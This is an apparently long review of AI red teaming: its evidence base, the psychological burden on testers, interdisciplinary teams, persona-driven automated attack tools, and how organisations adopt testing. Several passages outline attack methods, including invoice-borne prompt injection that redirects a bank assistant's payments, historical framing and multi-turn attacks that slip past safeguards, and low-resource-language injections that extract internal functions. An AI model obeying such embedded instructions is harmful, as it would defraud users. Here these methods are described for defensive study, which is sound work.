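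CSET discusses making AI companies more liable for the harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to test thoroughly. It warns that this harm is hard to quantify and that liability would not necessarily make companies more open. If companies were liable only for flaws they knew about, they could protect themselves by not testing. Extending liability to flaws that a reasonable test would have found would remove that protection.

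### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Some managers may resist red teaming because they think it achieves little. Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies or governments present red teaming as the answer to every risk of generative AI, it comes close to "security theater", which means precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers proposed or made repairs, but often described them too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues fear that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company says it ran a test but not what it found or fixed.

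They also found weaknesses in the tests. The aim was often as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers and event visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept repeating attacks that worked easily instead of exploring other risks. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private information. Product managers have some reason to be sceptical when they see testers spend their time on minor harms.

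The six releases are limited evidence that developers ignore red-team findings. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for public reports, so they probably missed models that failed testing and were never released, because companies rarely publish reports on those. The developers who did release their models may also have fixed enough problems to make release reasonable. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what companies do in private, and that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

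Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that there is "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming works, and respond with lessons and case studies from more than 100 Microsoft products. The cases show that a red team can find serious flaws in real products. But they come from the team whose usefulness is in question, and they can't show how the products would have fared with another kind of testing.

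CSET replies that people expect the wrong thing from red teaming, which measures security but does not improve it. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none remain. Majumdar and colleagues regard it as one small part of a larger set of tools. On this view, red teaming becomes theatre when a company announces that it has red teamed a product and expects customers to conclude that the product is safe.

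A sceptical manager can check whether an exercise is theatre by asking a few questions before it starts. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking how much risk is acceptable, who will make the repairs and how anyone will check that they worked, among other things. If the bank has fixed its release date whatever the testers find, and has assigned nobody to repair the assistant, the $60,000 test would bring it little more than publicity, and the product manager would be right to object. But the assistant might still pay a thief, so the manager should ask for a test whose findings can change the release.

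## What does red teaming cost the people who do it?

A tester who uploads the forged invoice to the bank's assistant 150 times is unlikely to face anything worse than boredom. A colleague who spends the same week posing as a suicidal borrower, to find out whether the assistant says something dangerous, has a much harder job. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal with no data of its own, distinguishes red teamers who look for bugs and security risks from those who provoke AI systems into racist, sexist or similarly hateful output. The second group has to read that output. Purely technical testers rarely see any, because a successful attack usually ends in a stolen file or a changed account number.

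### Why posing as an abuser can hurt

Content moderators, who review posts for social media companies, also see a great deal of violence, hatred and sexual abuse, but red teamers have to create such material themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay based on earlier research, quotes a red teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." It describes how a tester may take on the persona of a harasser or sex trafficker, invent a plan that such a person might use, and then judge how harmful the result is.

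In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed a tester who had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talked there, and then go through the material with the team. They found that the better testers were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for distress that comes from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs.

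A hostile chat with a language model is plausibly stressful at the time, even for someone who knows they are abusing a computer program. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave a simulated learner electric shocks for wrong answers. They knew that the learner wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, though still above the participants' resting level. The experiment doesn't show that the stress lasts.

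### What have researchers measured?

The clearest measurements from people doing red teaming come from a small South Korean experiment. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice, and judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

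Distress and negative emotions rose sharply among the 20 red teamers, and their view of their own group's standing worsened. Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Even so, 14 wanted more time, and some were proud of their successful attacks.

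Kim and colleagues' study had no control group, so the chatbots' replies may not have caused all of the distress. Participants drew on their own memories of discrimination to write the prompts, which could be upsetting without any AI. The researchers also took their second measurement straight after the task, so they don't know how long the effects lasted. Professional red teamers may work for months, but often on prejudices that don't target them.

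In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content moderators, data labellers and red teamers and interviewed 22. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep, and one could no longer watch programmes that involved crimes against children. However, only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, and most of those did other content work too. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40, so a full-time red teamer today could be worse off than these figures suggest.

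The best clinical evidence is about content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 of them, mainly in countries to which technology companies outsource the work. Nearly half scored above the usual cut-off for depression, and about a quarter above the one for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers also gave diagnostic interviews to 19 moderators in the Seattle area and to 26 people who did technical support or labelled harmless data. The moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio is very imprecise because the groups were so small. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but only one was diagnosed with PTSD after an interview. If anyone surveys red teamers, the questionnaire results might overstate PTSD in the same way.

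Pendse and colleagues argue from the experience of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and took no new measurements. The symptoms they report among red teamers come largely from *AURA* and press accounts, so their paper should not count as separate evidence of harm. They also mention an Anthropic study whose red teamers felt positive about their tasks. It seems safe to conclude that red teaming upsets some people while they are doing it, but nobody knows how many red teamers become ill.

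### Who gets the job?

Companies often give the work to people with little power to refuse it or to change how it is done. In one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. In another project, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Most red teams in their sample had ten members or fewer, although one technology company had 50.

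Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Some testers relied on colleagues for comfort, and one felt guilty about adding to those colleagues' distress.

A woman on a team that tested for AI-generated pornography at an e-commerce company said the work gradually moved from men to women. Most of the testers were men when she joined. A male colleague who resigned had told her that the images affected his sex life, and a manager said the work could harm men's physical health. Men who objected left or moved to other tasks. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and began sending female recruits to the team. In her account, the company responded to complaints about harmful work by giving it to people less likely to complain. This is one person's account of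 one company, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

Outsourcing shifts the burden to people outside the company that builds the model. Ren and colleagues heard of a very large outside team that labelled harmful content for compliance reviews. Gillespie and colleagues describe a shift towards outside vendors, often overseas, and note that Anthropic's early testing used several hundred untrained crowdworkers with instructions to "make the AI behave badly". They warn that workers' rights become harder to enforce as the work spreads among temporary and contract workers around the world. These workers may also be excluded from company benefits. A participant in *AURA* said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors".

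### How the burden weakens testing

When testers leave, the company loses knowledge that its written reports may not contain. Someone who has spent a year attacking the bank's assistant remembers which kinds of rewording got past earlier fixes and which developers to ask about the payment function. A new intern has to learn this from scratch. Poor prospects give testers another reason to leave. A content worker told Zhang and colleagues that there was no promotion or career path, and the way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave.

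Red teamers who stay may get worse at the job. One participant in *AURA* said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgment. A hardened red teamer might rate a reply as mild when it would badly frighten a customer. Pendse and colleagues add that lasting, uncontrollable stress can reduce creativity, which red teamers need to find new attacks, but they leave the effect on red teaming for future research to test.

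Low status also limits what a team can demand. A senior engineer can insist on a three-week delay, but an intern on a short contract would find that very hard. The tester who described the six-against-17 project, and whose boss hinted that the defenders should win, said that being outnumbered put the red team under social pressure. Redesigning the system means more work for the most senior engineers, and the people asking for it may need those engineers to recommend them for a permanent job.

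An employer may prefer not to find out how its testers are doing. Gillespie and colleagues note that monitoring their well-being can turn into workplace surveillance, and that very bad findings from it increase the employer's legal risk. Content moderators have already sued employers over PTSD. A cautious company could protect its testers, but it could also avoid the subject or test only for technical flaws.

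All of this evidence comes from individual accounts and reasoning. None of these studies followed red teamers over several years or compared testing at companies that treat them well with testing at companies that treat them badly. The burden is a plausible barrier to adoption, but its size is unknown, and it should matter much less where the work is mostly technical.

### Do the proposed protections work?

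Warnings and screening can keep some vulnerable people away from the work. Kim and colleagues told applicants about the offensive content, excluded seven who showed signs of trauma, and let participants stop at any time without losing pay. Five of the 20 participants still had worrying reactions. The researchers offered a guided breathing exercise after the final questionnaire, so they couldn't measure whether it helped.

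The evidence for **limits on exposure** is mixed. In *AURA*, people with more weekly hours of exposure tended to sleep worse, and earlier surveys of moderators linked more exposure to more distress. But in their larger sample, Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours of distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression, while a poor workplace culture was associated with more severe depression. Their study could have missed an effect of hours because it adjusted for distress about intrusive memories, which exposure may itself cause, and because the worst-affected people may have quit before the survey. Gauthier and colleagues still recommend daily limits, which seems sensible because limits have little downside.

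**Rotation** has even less evidence behind it. Pendse and colleagues suggest giving red teamers varied projects, based on research that recommended varied caseloads to prevent emotional exhaustion in social workers. No one appears to have tested this on red teamers. Moving people around can also go wrong, as it did when the e-commerce company relieved the men by giving the work to women. A fair rota would have to include everyone able to do the work, and perhaps some senior engineers.

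Counselling is common but underused. Everyone in the *AURA* survey reported access to professional support, but only 48 of the 67 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Those who used it generally found it useful. Some content moderators avoid counselling because they fear traumatising the counsellor or worry that their employer will hear what they said. Pendse and colleagues describe a study in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but using those services made no significant difference. This may be because the most distressed people are the most likely to seek help. Gillespie and colleagues warn event organisers not to take unused on-call therapists as a sign that nobody needed them.

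Confidentiality agreements can make it harder for testers to talk to anyone about their work. In a survey by Gauthier and colleagues, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had more severe symptoms, although the symptoms may have made them talk less. Pendse and colleagues suggest that an agreement covering a model's weaknesses may leave testers free to discuss how the work made them feel. An employer could remove any doubt by stating this in the contract.

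Some workers like blurred images and similar filters. In *AURA*, people who worked longer without a break tended to rate blurring and blocked-out faces as more useful. These ratings are opinions and don't measure the filters' effect on health. One participant preferred unfiltered images in order to understand the context. Blurring also doesn't help with text, which eight of the nine red teamers worked with.

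Red teamers who work with text can use prepared prompts instead of writing their own. One told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." But a fixed list covers only attacks somebody has already thought of. Pendse and colleagues also suggest borrowing "de-roling" from actors, who use routines to separate themselves from a character after a performance. A red teamer might use a different computer profile for hostile chats, then discuss with colleagues how it felt to play the abuser. This would leave testers free to invent attacks, but nobody has measured whether it protects them.

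Automated first screening could spare people from reading the most obvious cases. But one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that people have to label harmful material before software can learn to recognise it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for tools that support human testers instead of replacing them, partly to protect their well-being. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as software takes over routine labelling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive tasks. Pendse and colleagues expect a similar shift in red teaming, with people left to produce the extreme material that automated tools handle badly. Automation could therefore reduce testers' hours but make each remaining hour more distressing.

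## What do interdisciplinary teams add, and where do they fail?

People who recommend interdisciplinary red teams usually expect them to find failures that testers from a single profession would miss. They also expect more departments to accept the findings, because their own colleagues helped produce them. A team can achieve one of these benefits without the other. A lawyer might spot a serious problem that the engineers never agree to fix, or every department might accept a report that contains only what the engineers already knew. The two benefits therefore need separate evidence, and there is more for the first.

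### Four people test the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank asks an engineer, a fraud specialist, a lawyer and a customer-service worker to each spend a day trying to make its AI assistant fail.

| Tester | What they try | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Cuts the connection while the assistant is preparing a payment | The assistant tries again and prepares the payment twice |
| Fraud specialist | Poses as a customer whose supplier has just phoned with "new bank details" | The assistant calls the change routine and helps the customer pay a thief |
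| Lawyer | Asks for a promise that a missed mortgage payment will have no consequences | The assistant makes a promise that the bank may have to honour |
| Customer-service worker | Types "cancel it" after discussing two different payments | The assistant cancels the wrong one |

The fraud specialist's test also reveals a weakness in one of the bank's fixes. The separate screen where customers confirm a new payee protects them when an account number has changed without their knowledge. It does much less for a customer whom a fraudster has already persuaded by phone, because that customer expects a new number and will confirm it. Someone who deals with such calls every week is much more likely to think of this than an engineer is.

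A tester from another profession can be useful even if they find fewer flaws. Suppose a bank's AI assistant has 20 serious flaws and an engineer finds 12. A second engineer with the same training also finds 12, but 11 of them are the same, so together they find 13. A fraud specialist finds only six, but three of them are new, which would bring the first engineer's total to 15. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the testers' findings overlap. A second engineer who thought very differently from the first might add more than the fraud specialist.

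### What subject experts have contributed

Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) has used subject experts mainly to judge results, and in several operations relied on them to assess content that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate. A tester who doesn't know that a medical answer is dangerous will record it as harmless, even if the prompt that produced it was clever.

Experts can also help testers without attending the tests. Microsoft's red team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible harms by severity. The bank's arrears expert could write similar guidelines for conversations with worried borrowers.

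Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people from different cultures to help develop the tests, but their own results on language are mixed. They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the final stage of training was only in English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages. An English-speaking team might therefore learn a good deal about how a model behaves in other major languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less training data, and their testers used prompt injections in one such language to get a product to reveal its internal functions.

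All this comes from an experience report with no comparison group. The experts clearly helped, but nobody can tell how many of the failures Microsoft would have found without them.

A workshop on medical AI had the same limitation. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) reports on the workshop, held at a 2024 conference, where 46 people formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert, and looked for realistic medical questions that would draw a harmful answer from a language model. The organisers argue that clinicians can recognise weaknesses that developers may not. This is very plausible, but the workshop couldn't test it because every group included a clinician. The organisers also retried all the prompts two to four months later to see whether the weaknesses remained, which is good practice for any red team.

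In finance, specialist knowledge seems most useful for deciding what to test. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) finds a gap between general-purpose lists of AI risks and the risks a financial firm faces. It also finds that existing safeguards work mostly as content moderators. At the bank, such a safeguard might block an insult but allow a polite, confident and wrong statement about an overdraft. A red team working from a general list of risks could miss the same mistake.

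### Does training shape what people look for?

Even people with fairly similar training can disagree about what red teaming is. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as exploration of a vast space of possible prompts, and judged their work by how often attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. The other two saw it as classification. They decided beforehand what counted as a failure, such as hate speech or a self-contradiction, and measured how accurately they could detect it.

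At the bank, an explorer might generate thousands of invoices, looking for any wording that redirects a payment. A classifier might collect the assistant's replies to borrowers and label each one acceptable or harmful. The explorer is more likely to discover an attack nobody had imagined, while the classifier is more likely to notice that one reply in 50 gives bad advice.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They link exploration to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and classification to natural language processing. Their evidence is weak, because 14 of the 22 participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, yet only two thought of red teaming as classification. The two groups did test differently, however. Both participants who saw red teaming as classification studied conversations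 with several turns, but only one of the 20 who saw it as exploration did. Some attacks work only over several turns, because a model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user builds up to it gradually.

All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science and 15 were doctoral students, so the study can't show how a lawyer or a nurse would have approached the task. It does show a limit of working without such people. None of the 22 had done red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that only professionals could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

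The interviewees often had to make judgements outside their own fields. Two found it hard to say whether a model broke copyright law by supplying song lyrics. One of them also removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test collection because he disagreed with its creators' labels. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A lawyer would have known which rules applied, but might not have settled every case.

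Testers who read only one language can also miss contradictions between a model's replies in different languages. One interviewee asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. The English reply was harsh and sarcastic about the user going blind, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

### Can software imitate a mixed team?

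Bringing in a fraud specialist and a lawyer for every test is expensive, so a company might ask a language model to play them. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *PersonaTeaming*. They added personas, short descriptions of invented people with a job, a background and habits, to an existing automated tool that rewrites harmful requests to get them past a model's safeguards. The researchers wrote personas for two expert attackers and two ordinary users themselves. In other runs, a language model invented personas to suit each request. The team used up to 150 starting requests against six models from 2024 and 2025, and another model judged whether each attack had worked.

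| Persona | Attacks that succeeded | Variety of wording (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist (expert) | About 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Users invented by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

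All the expert personas raised the success rate. The two ordinary-user personas written by the researchers slightly lowered it. The user personas generated by the model had little effect on the rate but produced the most varied prompts.

These results are weaker evidence about mixed teams than they seem. The most successful persona, the historical revisionist, disguised harmful requests by setting them in the past, which any attacker could do. Historical settings also helped the other attackers. The words that set the stay-at-home mother's successful prompts apart included "1920s" and "prohibition era", which have little to do with her persona. The measure of variety has a similar weakness, because it counts shared words. Two prompts that exploit the same flaw in different words score as varied, but the bank wants its lawyer and its fraud specialist to find different flaws.

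Deng, Yan and colleagues also let 11 industry practitioners write their own personas and edit the prompts that the software produced. All 11 said the software had suggested directions they would not have thought of. Participants who edited the prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), but a person who keeps editing also gets more attempts. Those who wrote more personas had fewer successful attacks (−0.68). Everyone had practised with other methods for 20 minutes before trying the personas, so the study can't separate the benefit of personas from the benefit of practice.

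One participant said that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than like its members. Deng, Yan and colleagues agree that personas don't replace real people, and recommend that someone with relevant experience review the personas or help write them when the stakes are high. At the bank, the fraud specialist could describe a typical fraudster in a paragraph, let the software produce 200 variations, and throw out those that no fraudster would try.

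### Whoever writes the instructions shapes the result

A company can recruit a varied team and then give everyone the same narrow task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied widely. Some simply told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

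The researchers then tested how much the instructions mattered. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the target was simply "physical harm" in the broadest version, loss of life in the middle one, and instructions for making a particular poison in the most detailed one. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each set and used them against five models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

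More detailed instructions did not consistently make attacks more successful. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle version and 17.3% with the most detailed. The pattern varied by type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific, perhaps because models are most heavily guarded against well-known dangers. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

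Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. These two comparisons are weaker than the one on detail because the researchers didn't add or remove examples and definitions, but compared five existing texts that also differed in other ways. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker, but this doesn't rule out the effect of those other differences.

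The testers were AI agents, so the percentages may not apply to people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues suspect that a formal definition of harm can make an AI agent refuse, which a customer-service worker is unlikely to do. The study is better evidence for the general point that testers tend to find the kinds of harm named in their instructions. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change in the AI model under attack.

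In a mixed team, who writes the instructions may therefore matter as much as who carries them out. If an engineer writes "Make the assistant reveal another customer's data", the lawyer will spend the day looking for data leaks and may never ask for the promise about missed payments. The bank could instead ask each of the four testers to write their own task before seeing the engineer's.

### Nobody seems to have run the decisive comparison

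No published trial appears to compare mixed AI red teams with teams from a single discipline. The closest comparison concerns demographic groups. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people attack a language model in 8,360 conversations. When an attack targeted a particular group, such as women of a given ethnicity, members of that group judged some of the conversations and outsiders judged others. They conclude that matching judges to the group under attack makes the judgements more sensitive. This supports the idea that a red team's findings depend on who judges the replies, but a judge's profession may not have the same effect as their demographic group.

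Weidinger and colleagues also found a useful way to handle the disagreements that any mixed team will have. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. At the bank, the engineer might rate a reply to a borrower as harmless because every statement in it is true, while the arrears expert rates it as dangerous because it leaves out a deadline. Someone reading the written explanations would learn about the missing deadline, which an average of the two ratings would hide.

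A company with several products could run the missing trial. It would give teams of four engineers and teams of four people from different professions the same assistant, instructions and number of hours. People who didn't know which team had found which flaw would then count the distinct serious ones. The company would need several teams of each kind, since one brilliant engineer could decide a single contest. It should also compare the costs, because a lawyer's day may cost more than an engineer's. Feffer and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that such a comparison would help companies decide where to spend their money, but the organisers they studied had not published the figures needed for one.

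### Do colleagues accept a mixed team's findings?

The best evidence on acceptance comes from work on fairness, which, like red teaming, brings product teams unwelcome news. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, product managers and subject experts. They interviewed 17 of the practitioners and held five workshops where people in different jobs compared their experiences.

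People from different professions did not come to understand one another just by working together. Engineers tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought about what customers would experience but often couldn't turn that into a test. One designer said that conversations about fairness "stayed at a superficial level and went nowhere" when colleagues hadn't agreed what fairness meant for their own product.

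Some participants solved this by translating. A product manager used regular team meetings to have everyone examine the model's errors and discuss what each kind would mean in use. A data scientist in health care worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations. At the bank, someone would have to explain to the lawyer what "three successes in 150 attempts" means, and to the engineer why a promise about missed payments could be a serious failure even though no data leaked.

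Others attached their work to something that colleagues already accepted. One data scientist tried several times to introduce a fairness checklist, but the company refused each time. It did require every product team to complete a privacy questionnaire before a release, so the data scientist's team added some fairness questions to it, and nobody had to persuade the product teams to fill it in. People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness. The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement could last and wanted senior managers to provide proper resources.

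A product manager won engineers' attention by scoring their work from 1 to 10, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Several participants used numbers this way but doubted that the numbers captured the problem. Their doubt is reasonable, because if the bank's assistant gives good advice to 49 borrowers and tells the fiftieth to ignore a court letter, it scores 98% even though that customer may lose their home.

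The people who did the translating often got little credit. Most of their employers did not count fairness work in annual evaluations. A machine-learning engineer wrote a free introductory course for colleagues in their spare time, and the company later made it standard material for new staff. Keeping it up to date sometimes took several major revisions in a week. Another participant described engineers leaving the conversation and walking out of meetings, which left the participant with most of the remaining work. When a designer scheduled a second workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer in the first.

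If one enthusiastic employee does all the translating between disciplines without pay or recognition, the cooperation may end when that person changes jobs. This is a serious weakness in the case for mixed teams. Security champions, who link development teams to security specialists, could face the same problem.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues did not measure how often product teams acted on what they heard. They also recruited only people who had already worked with other professions on fairness, so their study excludes companies where nobody had tried this. Red teamers may sometimes have an easier task, since a payment to a thief needs less explanation than an unfair recommendation. To measure acceptance properly, a company would have to track how many findings from mixed and single-discipline teams it fixed in the months after the tests.

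### When experts stand in for users

An expert may know a field well without knowing how people will react to an AI system. One engineer told Ren and colleagues about psychologists who helped design and test an AI therapy system. The psychologists contributed standard clinical assessment questionnaires. The engineer saw nothing wrong with the questionnaires themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI system sent them. Long assessments could make some users anxious or unwilling to continue, so the company shortened them.

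Ren and colleagues take this as a warning that knowledge of conventional therapy doesn't transfer directly to AI therapy. The warning seems right, but the account comes from one engineer, without the psychologists' or users' side. Shortening a questionnaire can also make it less accurate, and the engineer didn't say whether anyone had checked the short version. The psychologists may have misjudged what users would tolerate but still been right about what a proper assessment requires. The company needed both the psychologists and the users to learn whether a questionnaire was accurate and whether people would complete it.

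Most of the red teamers in the same study had little contact with users. Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were trying to protect and got vague answers, such as teenagers whose mental state the system might affect, or "only consumers" of a shopping platform. One testing firm did bring users into its red team, but it chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. The same firm had surveyed users of a weather and disaster alert system and concluded that older people who received one false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A security tester looking for a way into the system would probably not have counted this loss of trust as damage.

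A comparison by Weidinger and colleagues suggests that testers' concerns can differ widely from users' complaints. They took conversations from three red-teaming projects and real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory, and sorted them into 20 groups by subject. The group about advice and recommendations contained about 30% of the flagged conversations but less than 1.5% of those from each red-teaming project. The testers had concentrated on subjects such as crime, passwords and prejudice.

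The red teams' priorities may still have been right, because users can flag answers that are merely unhelpful and will rarely report that a model is willing to explain how to commit a crime. But bad advice can also do serious harm, for example to a borrower in arrears, and these red teams hardly looked for it. The bank could read a sample of complaints about its assistant, with customers' permission, before deciding what to test. When that isn't possible, a customer-service worker is a useful substitute, although they seldom hear from customers who follow bad advice without complaining.

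### Experts without a say

Companies can also invite experts and then ignore most of what they know. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI projects often limited domain experts to collecting data and gave them little part in design or decisions. Similarly, the crisis-management expert in their own interviews tested a government chatbot against a list of forbidden terms, though someone with no knowledge of crises could have done much of that work.

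In-house experts may have the same conflicts of interest as other internal testers, and Gillespie and colleagues add that companies don't generally reward red teamers for linguistic, legal or ethical knowledge. Outside experts are freer to criticise, but Feffer and colleagues warn that the way a company selects them can introduce bias. For example, a bank that wants to release a product without controversy could choose a lawyer known to be relaxed about such products.

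Giving every expert a veto would create other problems. The psychologists might have used one to keep the long questionnaires, and the bank's lawyer might block any reply that mentions money. A more modest rule would let the arrears expert mark a reply as dangerous and require the product manager to fix it or explain in writing why not. The product manager would still make the release decision.

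## What has helped organisations adopt red teaming?

Researchers have proposed many ways to get companies to red team their AI, but nobody appears to have measured whether any of them works. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software security, where researchers followed development teams after penetration tests, training and the appointment of security champions. Developers in these studies usually learned something, but whether they changed how they worked seems to have depended mostly on how much time and support they got.

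### Testing from design onwards

When red teamers arrive after the developers have finished, any serious finding may mean redoing completed work. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teamers from the start, before a company has spent much on a design. They also expect testers to seem less disruptive at that stage, because the system is still changing.

Majumdar and colleagues propose that a red team start work before there is a model to attack. It would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all and have everyone involved state what the system must never do. During design, it would examine how the parts could fail together, how people might game the system or trust it too much, and whether the plans include monitoring. Once the developers start collecting data and writing code, it would check who could tamper with the data, which outside software the product depends on, and what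 an attacker could do at each connection between the model and older systems. They give no example of a company that has followed this proposal.

For the bank's assistant, much of this can be done in a meeting with a drawing of the system. One person plays the fraudster and follows an invoice from the customer's upload, through the software that extracts the text, to the model and the payment function. At each step, the others ask what would happen if the text contained an instruction. They would soon notice that the payment function accepts any account number the model supplies, with no other check. Adding a confirmation screen is easier at this stage, when only the drawing has to change, than six months later, when part of the app would have to be rebuilt.

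The meeting can't show how often the hidden instruction succeeds or how the assistant talks to a frightened borrower, because both depend on the particular model. The bank still needs to run its 150 attempts before release.

Developers seem able to hold a threat assessment meeting without much help. *Incorporating Software Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022) describes short workshops with 88 developers at eight organisations, whose products included mapping, retail and trading software. In one session, each group discussed the question "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" and then voted for the most likely and most damaging threats. The researchers gave no training in threat modelling, yet they judged that every group produced an adequate assessment. Two of the eight groups had already been assessing threats, and by the end six were. For an AI product, someone in the meeting would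 also need to know that a language model may follow instructions in a document it is given.

Making these sessions compulsory may achieve less than expected. Mink and colleagues recommend a secure development lifecycle for machine learning, a set of security tasks built into each stage of the work, partly because it would reserve time for those tasks. But Weir, Becker and colleagues, in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, cite a survey in which only 30% of 46 developers who specialised in secure software used such a lifecycle. In another survey, two of 40 developers did. Both surveys are small and neither is recent, but they suggest that many developers ignore a process written by someone else.

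Organisations also need someone who can act on early findings, if necessary by stopping the release. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has that power, but that alone is not enough. At one organisation that Weir and colleagues worked with, products needed a security team's approval, but the team gave developers no guidance and was not approachable for help. It also kept details of security incidents confidential, so the developers couldn't learn from them.

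The bank could give the release decision to an executive who isn't responsible for the launch date, and agree the conditions for stopping the release before anyone writes code. One condition could be that an uploaded document changes a payee in any of 150 attempts. Three successful attacks would then stop the release without a debate about whether three is too many.

### Security champions

A security champion is a member of a development team who promotes security and links the team to security specialists. The role addresses two barriers, isolation between teams and the lack of a responsible person. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into fast-moving software development, reports that programmers are less likely to see a champion from their own team as an outsider who holds up their work.

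Mink and colleagues want champions in machine-learning teams too. A company can recruit them, or it can look for people who already care about security, give them chances to learn and reward their work. The engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked would be an obvious candidate.

Champions may lack the expertise or resources to build a defence, so Mink and colleagues would add a specialist in machine-learning security. For companies that can't afford one, they suggest that someone on the security team learn enough about models to recommend simple measures, such as removing sensitive training data. They also warn that other developers may leave all security work to the designated expert.

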